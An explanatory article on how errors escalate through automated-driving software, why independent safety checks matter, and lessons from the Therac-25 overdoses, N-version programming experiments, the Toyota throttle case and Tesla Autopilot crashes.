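# Self-driving car failures, missing independent oversight, and how errors escalate in safety-critical AI

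## How automated cars decide, and what makes a check independent

Automated cars use cameras, radar, laser scanners and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road. A robotaxi from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. In both, software estimates what is around the car, forecasts the next few seconds and picks a path, many times a second.

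Serious crashes involving automated cars have more often begun with a small mistake early in the software than with a single broken part. The mistake grew as it passed through later steps, and it reached the brakes or steering because no person or system outside that chain was in a position to stop it. For any such crash, it therefore matters where in the chain the mistake began and who or what could have caught it.

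### From a pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car covers about 14 metres every second and needs about 14 metres to stop when braking hard on a dry road. That leaves 36 metres, or 2.6 seconds, for everything that has to happen before the brakes take effect. In that time, she walks roughly the width of a lane.

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of driving software, divides the classical design into sensing, perception, planning and control, and divides perception further into detection, tracking and prediction. Each part is a separate program whose output is much smaller than its input.

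Sensing produces the most data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports over 426 gigabytes per kilometre for a Waymo car at 24 km/h, or nearly 3 gigabytes a second. The sensors pass on camera images, radar returns and distance measurements from lidar, a laser scanner. Anything a parked van hides from the sensors is missing from this data.

Detection turns the sensor data into boxes. The woman is represented by a position, a length, width and height, a heading, and the label "pedestrian" with a confidence score. The same network usually finds the object and classifies it, but either task can fail on its own, as when the box is right and the label is wrong. Later stages receive these outputs instead of the image, so whether she is looking at the car or at her phone is lost unless an engineer designed an output for it. Any candidate object whose score fell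 below the cut-off is also lost.

The tracker then links boxes from successive moments and gives each object a lasting identity. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which extrapolates an object's last known motion to the present and then corrects the estimate with the new measurement. The woman's speed and direction come mostly from this step. If the tracker fails to match her new box to her earlier ones, it creates a new object with no motion history and loses the evidence that she was crossing.

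Prediction extends her track several seconds into the future. Older methods apply hand-written rules of motion, while the learned methods that now dominate also use the road layout and the movements of others nearby. The label strongly affects the prediction because a motion model for a pedestrian allows a sudden sideways step, unlike one for a parked car. The system then passes on one or a few likely paths and discards the rest.

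The planner computes a trajectory that avoids those paths. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how the control software then converts the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. A brake command is little more than a number, and it doesn't include how confident the detector was about the person it detected.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the full cycle, which ends with the car observing the results of its action before it senses again and the cycle repeats. Repetition offers some protection, because an object missed in one frame is usually detected in the next, but it offers less protection against a mistake that lasts 2.6 seconds.

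Engineers build cars this way because they can upgrade one module at a time and trace a mistake to its source. But the modules pass little information to each other, often only basic quantities such as position, velocity and acceleration. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) concludes that existing pipelines have no practical way to stop errors accumulating across stages while still running in real time. The modules also have different targets. A detection team may work to raise a benchmark score that is only weakly related to good planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this mismatch as the origin of the rival approach, in which developers train the whole chain together around the final driving behaviour.

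Wayve and NVIDIA are among the companies pursuing these "end-to-end" systems. The term is a little misleading, since most of them keep a good deal of internal structure. But Stratil and colleagues point out that a system that maps sensor data straight to a driving plan can lose its explicit perception outputs, which makes it harder to explain and validate. With a pipeline, an engineer or a second computer can look up whether there was a box around the woman, but an end-to-end system may not produce boxes at all.

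### Who is driving: Level 2 and Level 4

Safety depends more on that chain when no person is also watching the road. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary for levels of automation, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). A level applies to whichever feature is switched on at the time, so one car can operate at several levels.

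At Level 2, which SAE calls "partial driving automation", the system steers and controls speed. US regulators classify these systems as driver assistance, a term SAE uses for Level 1. The human driver must watch for hazards, respond to them and supervise the system throughout. By definition, a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events.

At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. If a relevant part fails or the car is about to leave that domain, the system itself must bring the car to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition". A stopped car may still be in danger, for example in a live traffic lane. People on board are passengers and have no duty to intervene. At Level 3, the system also drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted.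 Engineers use the term "automated driving system", or ADS, only for Levels 3 to 5.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 automation for the public as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "System drives, you ride".

These levels describe roles, not skill. The manufacturer chooses the level, and SAE International states that a role is what the design expects of someone, regardless of what that person does. A driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver. Every Level 2 car therefore has a driver assigned to supervise the automation, but the level doesn't indicate whether that driver is watching the road.

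### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. The engineering definitions mostly follow *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

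A detector's training images might include hardly anyone carrying a large object. That gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months of ordinary driving. The fault becomes active when a woman steps off the kerb holding a mattress and the detector outputs no box, or a box with the wrong label. This output is an error, and it is latent if no alarm goes off. It becomes a failure when it affects the car's behaviour and the car doesn't slow down.

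The sequence of fault, error and failure repeats from one module to the next. The detector's failure is an external fault for the tracker, where it produces an error that passes in the same way to prediction and planning. Error escalation is the worst case of this process, in which later steps pass on, hide or enlarge an error until it causes harm. Most errors don't get that far, because a later measurement overwrites them, the planner never uses the wrong value, or a safeguard catches them.

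Under the 2004 definitions, a service can fail even when it meets its specification, if the specification described the job badly. A detector can meet every written requirement and still miss the mattress because no requirement covered mattresses. Avižienis and colleagues also define trust as accepted dependence, so the less a system can tolerate another system's failures, the more it trusts that system, perhaps without anyone having chosen this. A planner with no fallback for a pedestrian the detector misses trusts the detector completely.

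### Five places for a check

Independence is a matter of degree. A check on an automated car can fall short of it in four ways, and almost no real check avoids all four. It may use the same data as the system it checks. It may rely on the same assumptions, such as the same training set or the same list of dangerous situations. It may lack the authority to act on what it finds. Or the people responsible for it may have a stake in the result.

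The closest place to put a check is on the car itself, as a second system that can reject the main system's plan and trigger a stop (a "doer/checker" design). In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor receives the proposed trajectory and the tracks of relevant objects, then returns either "allow" or "intervene". If those tracks come from the main system, a pedestrian the detector missed is also missing from the monitor's input, so the monitor has no basis for intervening. Aslam and colleagues built a more separate check, a backup processing path without machine learning that groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them (rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians). The backup relies on different assumptions from the main path, but their inputs still overlap because the main path can also use lidar. When the two paths disagree, the car needs another way to tell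 which is right.

Safeguards that sound separate may not be independent. SAE International classifies automatic emergency braking as a different system from driving automation, but notes that driving automation may share processors or code with other systems on the vehicle. And although a computer has no stake in the answer, the company that sets its alarm threshold does, because every false alarm jolts a customer.

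A human driver scores well on all four counts, with their own eyes, a lifetime of experience gained outside any training set, a brake pedal, and a strong personal interest in not crashing. But people pay less attention when they supervise a machine that usually works, a weakness researchers call automation complacency.

People outside the car are less independent of it. In the remote control centre that Aslam and colleagues describe, operators watch the vehicle's camera images and lidar data and step in when the monitoring systems raise an alert. They can order an emergency stop. Remote assistance usually gives a person less control, letting them advise the car but not steer it. In either arrangement, the person may never be alerted if the car's software registers no problem.

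Only a check running on the car or a person supervising it can act in time to protect the woman in the road. A safety department, an outside assessor or a public authority works over weeks or years, so it can protect her only by finding the mattress problem before that day.

The company's own safety department has the best access to the code, the test results and the records of near misses. Under ISO 26262, the main international standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, companies rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how controllable it is. The rating determines how rigorous and how independent the checking must be. But independence inside a company is limited, because the department's staff share an employer with the people they check and often share their view of the dangers. It matters most whether they can hold back a release that management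 wants, especially in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and need no government approval before sale.

An outside assessor has a different employer, which helps, although the company may be paying for the assessment. The assessor typically reviews a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That evidence comes largely from the company's logs, which may leave out important details. In an example invented by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four mistakes", the assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor working from such coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to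 be cautious. To have separate inputs, the assessor would need access to the raw data or tests of its own, and to have authority, it would need to be able to stop the launch with a bad report.

Public bodies have no product to sell, and the two that matter most in the United States have almost opposite powers. NHTSA writes the safety standards and can require a manufacturer to recall vehicles that don't meet them or that have a safety defect. Manufacturers start many recalls voluntarily, while others follow an NHTSA investigation or a court order. Manufacturers must notify the agency of safety defects, and its Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 systems. Much of NHTSA's information therefore comes from the companies it regulates.

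The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their probable cause, but does not assign blame or liability. Its former chairman Christopher Hart described it as "not a regulator, can only recommend". According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress moved the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because an accident may expose deficiencies in the system that the department runs and regulates. The same reasoning applies to NHTSA, which is part of that department and may have to find fault with its own rules when it investigates a crash. Although the board cannot compel anyone to act, recipients had carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 recommendations it had closed by August 2024, across all kinds of transport.

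The NTSB is not fully separate from industry either. Under its party system, it may invite companies whose products were involved in an accident to help with fact-finding, because they have the technical knowledge. But it excludes lawyers and insurers, and it does its own analysis.

The NTSB's separation from the White House has weakened. Reuters' *Todd Inman* (2026) reported that the administration dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 and another member, Todd Inman, in March 2026. Inman said he was given no explanation. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that presidents may remove members of independent agencies at will, overturning a 1935 precedent (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Hoff's *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (2026) reported that a federal judge relied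 on that decision in rejecting Brown's lawsuit. The board remains outside the department whose rules it may criticise, but the president can now remove its members at will.

### Why shared causes dominate

A little arithmetic shows how much independence is worth. The figures here are illustrative and describe no real car.

Suppose a car has two safeguards, and each misses 1 hazard in 1,000. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both miss the same hazard is

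1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that defeats both at once. It might be low sun blinding a camera that both use, or a gap in training data that both inherited. Out of a million hazards, each safeguard still misses 1,000. Fifty of those are now shared misses, and the other 950 are the safeguard's own. The two sets of 950 overlap only by coincidence:

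- shared misses: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 50 in a million
- coincidental misses: 0.00095 × 0.00095 ≈ 0.0000009, or about 1 in a million
- together: about 51 in a million, or roughly 1 in 20,000

The pair fails about fifty times as often as first calculated, though each safeguard on its own is as reliable as before. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure, and in this example it accounts for about 98% of the hazards that get past both safeguards.

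If engineers cut each safeguard's own misses tenfold but leave the shared ones alone, the joint rate falls only from 51 in a million to 50. Adding a third safeguard with the same blind spot helps about as little. Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% lowers the joint rate to about 11 in a million. The shared portion has to fall to around 0.1% before separate misses that happen to coincide add as much to the joint rate as shared ones.

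The share of hazards that both safeguards miss is also the hardest to measure. A company can estimate how often one safeguard misses by testing it alone, but it will see few hazards that both miss until its cars have driven a very long way. Building the safeguards separately doesn't guarantee that this share is small. Avižienis and colleagues point out that even unrelated faults can produce similar errors, especially when the fault is an omission, as when two teams with no contact both fail to account for the mattress.

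## What earlier machine accidents had taught, 1983 to 2013

Engineers had strong evidence of the dangers of weak and missing safety checks well before driverless cars carried passengers. Much of it came from a radiotherapy machine whose makers had replaced hardware safeguards with software. Research on plant operators and duplicate programs showed the limits of two obvious remedies, adding a human monitor and adding a second program. By 2013, lawyers were arguing about the same weaknesses in the throttle of an ordinary Toyota.

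### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays, and installed only eleven of the machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct how the machines massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987.

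In electron mode, magnets spread a narrow beam to a safe width. X-ray mode needs a beam current about 100 times larger. The beam strikes a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens them out and absorbs much of their energy. A turntable carries the parts for both modes and swings the right set into the beam. If it stops in the wrong place, the patient can receive the raw beam.

AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL left many of them out and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years, partly from older routines. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors but still put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

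On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's bending magnets, and because of a programming mistake it checked for edits only during the first part of that time. The turntable therefore moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software never checked that the turntable position matched the beam settings, and the screen showed the treatment as verified.

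When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. The display showed that only 6 of the 202 units she had requested had been delivered. She pressed "P" for "proceed", as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she didn't know that the patient had felt a shock and was getting up to get help. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180. He died of complications five months later.

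The fault here was a few misplaced lines of code, and the error was a mismatch between turntable and beam. A dose meter should have exposed the failure, an overdose, but the beam was so dense that it saturated the meter's sensors and made them read low.

The Tyler operator had little reason to suspect an overdose. She testified that her training had led her to believe one was virtually impossible because there were "so many safety mechanisms". The machine also stopped often, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a pause, operators could press "P" to continue up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

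By then AECL had received several warnings. In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and he said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers said it couldn't. In July, in Hamilton, Ontario, an operator pressed "P" repeatedly because the display read "no dose", while the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but couldn't reproduce the problem. It redesigned the switch arrangement anyway and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

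That number also gave hospital staff false confidence in the machine. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed unexplained burns in December 1985, AECL wrote that the machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not believed a malfunction was possible after such an improvement. AECL staff also told the physicist at Tyler that they knew of no overexposures, although the company had investigated the Hamilton injury months earlier.

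After the Hamilton accident, the clinic's consultant recommended a potentiometer, a simple electrical device that would measure the turntable's position without relying on the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent interlock of this kind in November 1985, five months before the Tyler deaths began, but AECL did not install one. The regulator also wanted dose faults to force a full reset. Instead, AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

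The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the bug after a second Tyler patient suffered a fatal overdose on 11 April 1986. He and the operator retraced her keystrokes, and with practice he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be quick. The company then wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the danger.

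In January 1987 a different bug caused an overdose of another patient in Yakima. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter read zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press "set" at that moment. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. An AECL manager said that changes the company had planned after Tyler but not yet installed would have prevented the accident.

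The FDA now asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine use, and an FDA director wrote that he wasn't convinced the software was free of other dangerous defects. AECL's final repairs included the potentiometer and a hardware circuit to cut the beam after a single excessive pulse, both of which would protect against bugs nobody had found.

The best evidence for the value of separate hardware comes from the older Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever new students began using the machine. He traced this to unusual ways of editing the settings, and found the same bug that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because the protective circuits kept the beam off.

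Leveson and Turner did not have access to AECL's internal development files, and nobody established which software errors, if any, caused the Therac-25 accidents in Marietta and Hamilton or the first one in Yakima. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that nearly all software-related accidents have come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. In these cases, the program did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong or incomplete. She also found that companies were still replacing hardware backups with software thirty years later.

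### The person left to monitor

With the hardware gone, the Tyler operator was one of the few remaining checks, but she had no working way to see an overdose. Better displays would have helped her, but Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a well-informed person is badly placed to supervise a machine and take over from it. Bainbridge was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft.

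Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which is often watching the automation and stepping in when it fails. Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

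Taking over is even harder, because manual skill fades without use, and an expert who has spent months monitoring may be a beginner again. Conditions at takeover are also likely to be abnormal and so require more skill than usual. The person also starts without a clear picture of events. Bainbridge noted that operators in manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a driver has only seconds when a car suddenly hands back control.

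Asking people to judge whether the computer is right poses a deeper problem. Designers install the computer because it weighs more information, faster, than a person can, so the person can't follow each decision as it happens and can only check whether the results look acceptable. Even that check may come too late. Automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and hide it until it is too large to correct, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

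She considered several remedies. If stopping is cheap and simple, the system should stop automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. When failures unfold more slowly, a human can respond, but only with practice from regular hands-on control or time in a simulator. Simulators can't rehearse faults that nobody has imagined. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice from their ordinary work, so the most reliable systems, which provide the least practice, may need the most spending on training.

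*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page paper that argues from other people's research, and Bainbridge did not test her remedies. The Therac-25 accidents also differ from the case that worried her most, in which operators see almost nothing go wrong. The staff in Tyler saw stoppages constantly and had learned to treat them as harmless. Either experience can lead operators to assume that nothing is wrong.

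### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If people make poor monitors, a second program might do better. In "N-version programming", separate teams write several programs for the same job, and a voting step takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, engineers were already using pairs of programs in real systems. The flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected if two programs disagreed for long enough, and on Swedish railways a disagreement turned the signals red.

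The reliability calculations behind this approach assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simplified missile-defence program that had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

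The researchers then ran every program on one million randomly generated inputs and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Each answer consisted of 241 values, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure. The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

The programs' failures were far from independent. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 125 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. At least four programs failed on 361 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them. Knight and Leveson's test statistic for the gap between the observed and expected numbers was 100.51. If the failures were independent, it would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time.

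Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and every input that made the second program fail also made the first fail. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. More likely, some parts of a problem are hard for nearly everyone.

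The most persistent critics were Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Avižienis was first author on the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. The four objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual classroom process, a small problem and too little testing. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In their own study, six teams produced 82 faults during development, and only one pair of faults was identical.

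Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and that quite different faults in unrelated parts of two programs had often made them do so. The UCLA team had counted faults but published no failure rates, so its results couldn't show independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included Kelly had since run 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

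That replication largely rebuts the complaint that the result came from sloppy student work. But as Knight and Leveson acknowledged, they had tested only one problem, with programs of about 300 to 1,000 lines. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) still described the correlation of faults as "debatable".

In the experiment, voting among three programs still reduced failures. According to the 1990 reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a voting group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about 1 in a million. Because of common-cause failures, an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

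### Toyota's throttle computer

Similar questions arose about ordinary cars once electronics replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the throttle. In Toyota's system, a sensor measures the pedal's position and a computer controls how far the throttle opens. After many drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, NHTSA asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause.

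In February 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. NHTSA also tested cars at its research centre in Ohio. The only causes the two agencies identified were sticking pedals and trapped pedals, both mechanical problems that were already known.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) is 177 pages long, with another 134 pages on software. Even so, the firm Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to work out how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

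The dispute came before an Oklahoma jury in October 2013. *Embedded Expert* (2013) reports that in 2007 Jean Bookout, 76, left a freeway in a 2005 Toyota Camry, sped down the off-ramp and crashed. She was seriously hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota maintained that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Her lawyers blamed the throttle software and called two experts: Michael Barr, who had examined Toyota's source code, and Philip Koopman.

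Much of their testimony concerned the checks on the main processor, which ran many small programs, called tasks, at the same time. A "watchdog" timer restarts such a processor if the software stops signaling the timer. Ideally, every task has to send a signal. EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware* explains that Toyota's watchdog needed a signal only from a clock-driven routine, which in most cases would keep running after another task had stopped. The throttle task could therefore fail without the watchdog restarting the processor.

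A second processor monitored the main one. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reported the experts' testimony that Toyota had never checked this processor's source code, which came from the supplier Denso, even as executives assured Congress that the engine software couldn't be at fault. If a critical task stopped running, the second processor would return the throttle to idle about a fifth of a second after the driver next pressed or released the brake. A driver who was already braking and kept her foot down would not have triggered this protection.

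Barr concluded that the death of one task, which the court record calls "Task X", had more likely than not caused the crash. According to slides by Koopman (2014), 150 feet of skid marks implied that the throttle was open while Bookout was braking. But Raftery (2013), in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, called the skid-mark data "very confusing" and complained that the discussion in court had mixed up the parking brake and the foot brake.

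The jury found against Toyota. Its verdict doesn't strictly contradict the 2011 study, which failed to find a defect but didn't show that none exists. In Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr says his team found the malfunction that NASA had looked for and missed. But Barr was the plaintiffs' expert, and the standard in a civil trial is "more likely than not", which is well short of demonstrating that the throttle opened this way on that road. *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reported that in a separate federal case the company had asked the judge to strike Barr's report as an improper new theory of the defect. Barr doubted that anyone could find his 800-page report outside the court system, so other engineers had little chance to check it.

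The cause of the Oklahoma crash remains disputed, but the criticism of Toyota's safeguards doesn't depend on it. In any car, a watchdog timer that takes a clock signal as evidence that the software is working will miss most tasks that have stopped running. NHTSA was not responsible for catching such a weakness before the cars went on sale. The National Academies' *Review of NHTSA Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* noted that the agency does not regard "prove out" as part of its mission and does not design its defect investigations for that purpose. Toyota was responsible for proving the throttle safe but, according to the testimony, had not examined the code in its own second processor.

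## The driver as the only check in Tesla Autopilot, 2016 to 2025

The main safeguard in Tesla's Autopilot was the driver, whereas the safeguards in dispute at Toyota were a timer and a second processor.

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a speed the driver has set and slows down behind slower vehicles, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they make a Level 2 system, which relies on the driver to catch its mistakes. Teslas also have forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these share some of Autopilot's sensors, and in the cars described here Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane. If Autopilot missed an object because of its unusual shape or angle, the emergency braking was likely to miss it too.

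That left the driver, who is a useful check only while paying attention. Tesla therefore needed some way to check the driver.

### Hands or eyes

Tesla chose to measure torque, the turning force a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. The weight of a resting hand is usually enough to register. If the car detects no torque for a set time, it flashes a message, then sounds chimes, and finally slows to a stop with its hazard lights on.

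This method can warn a driver who is watching the road with a very light grip and fail to warn one who rests a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) explains that using the turn signal or a scroll wheel on the steering wheel also reset the timer.

The main alternative is a camera pointed at the driver. The 2018 Cadillac CT6 had one on the steering column that used infrared light to track the driver's head position, and other systems estimate where the eyes are looking. A camera can detect a face turned towards a phone within a second or two, whatever the hands are doing. It can't show whether a driver facing the road has taken in what is there, but head position and gaze are much more closely related to attention than torque is. Tesla began using a cabin camera to monitor drivers in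 some models in 2021, after the three crashes described next.

### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 a 40-year-old man was driving a Model S along US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across his path. Neither the Tesla nor its driver braked, and the car went under the trailer at 74 mph. The trailer tore off the roof, and the driver died. The NTSB calculated in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other.

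The car's log contains no sign that the software detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Tesla had not designed the emergency braking for crossing traffic, and neither had the other manufacturers that NHTSA asked.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed with a chime six times. The system counted a touch on the wheel as compliance and restarted the warning sequence, so it never reached the second chime. The driver's last recorded action, almost two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph. The NTSB could not establish why he wasn't watching the road.

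The owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. US-27A has a central divider, but traffic also crosses it at junctions. The software classed US-27A as a "preferred" road and allowed Autopilot to drive at up to 90 mph there, but it did not use the type of road to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long.

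### Mountain View, 2018

At Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, the software made the first mistake, rather than failing to react to someone else's as it had at Williston. A 38-year-old Apple engineer was driving to work in a Model X on US Highway 101. An exit lane splits off the highway to the left, leaving a widening triangle of pavement that ends at a concrete barrier. The painted line on the triangle's right edge, next to his lane, had faded.

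The car's log allowed the NTSB to reconstruct the last six seconds:

- 5.9 seconds before impact, Autosteer turned the car left towards the triangle. The vision software had momentarily lost track of the lane lines.
- 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was fully inside the triangle. The vehicle it had been following had stayed in the lane, so the cruise control no longer detected anything ahead and began accelerating from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75.
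- The car hit the end of the barrier at 71 mph, with no collision warning and no braking.

The error escalated within a few seconds. The cruise control sped the car up, as its designers intended when the lane ahead is empty, but the car was no longer in a lane, and the extra speed made the steering error more dangerous. The emergency braking could not intervene because Tesla had not designed it to detect roadside barriers.

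A game was open on the driver's phone, and the phone's logs show the same game active during his commute on each of the four previous days. The data don't establish whether he was holding the phone. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the final six seconds. It gave no warning because, on that kind of road and with a vehicle ahead, it allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel before the first alert.

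The driver had caught this error before. On 27 February and 19 March, Autosteer had pulled left at what appears to be the same place, and both times he had steered back within two seconds. After the second incident, he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost hit the median again. The human check therefore worked at least twice, but his steering did not fix the software, so he had to catch the error every time.

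US-101 is a limited-access highway, so it was broadly the kind of road Tesla intended Autosteer for. But Tesla also told drivers on screen not to use Autosteer where lane markings were faded or ambiguous, and relied on them, rather than the software, to judge when that was the case.

The crash cushion at the end of the barrier, a safeguard unrelated to Tesla, also failed. A Toyota Prius had hit it at more than 75 mph eleven days before the Tesla crash, and the Prius driver survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage. Road workers noticed it eight days after the Prius crash, but the state had not yet replaced the cushion when the Tesla crashed. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

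### Delray Beach, 2019

Nearly three years after Williston, much the same crash happened elsewhere in Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a truck left a farm driveway in Delray Beach on 1 March 2019, slowed for a stop sign without stopping, and crossed US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. A Model 3 traveling at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone struck the trailer and passed underneath. The car's 50-year-old driver died.

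Tesla told investigators that the camera system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that the camera and radar had never agreed on an object. Emergency braking required them to agree. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but it also means that the car may not brake for an object that only one sensor detects.

The driver had turned on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no torque on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the torque monitor was set to give its first warning after about 25 seconds, which would have been too late even if the monitor worked perfectly.

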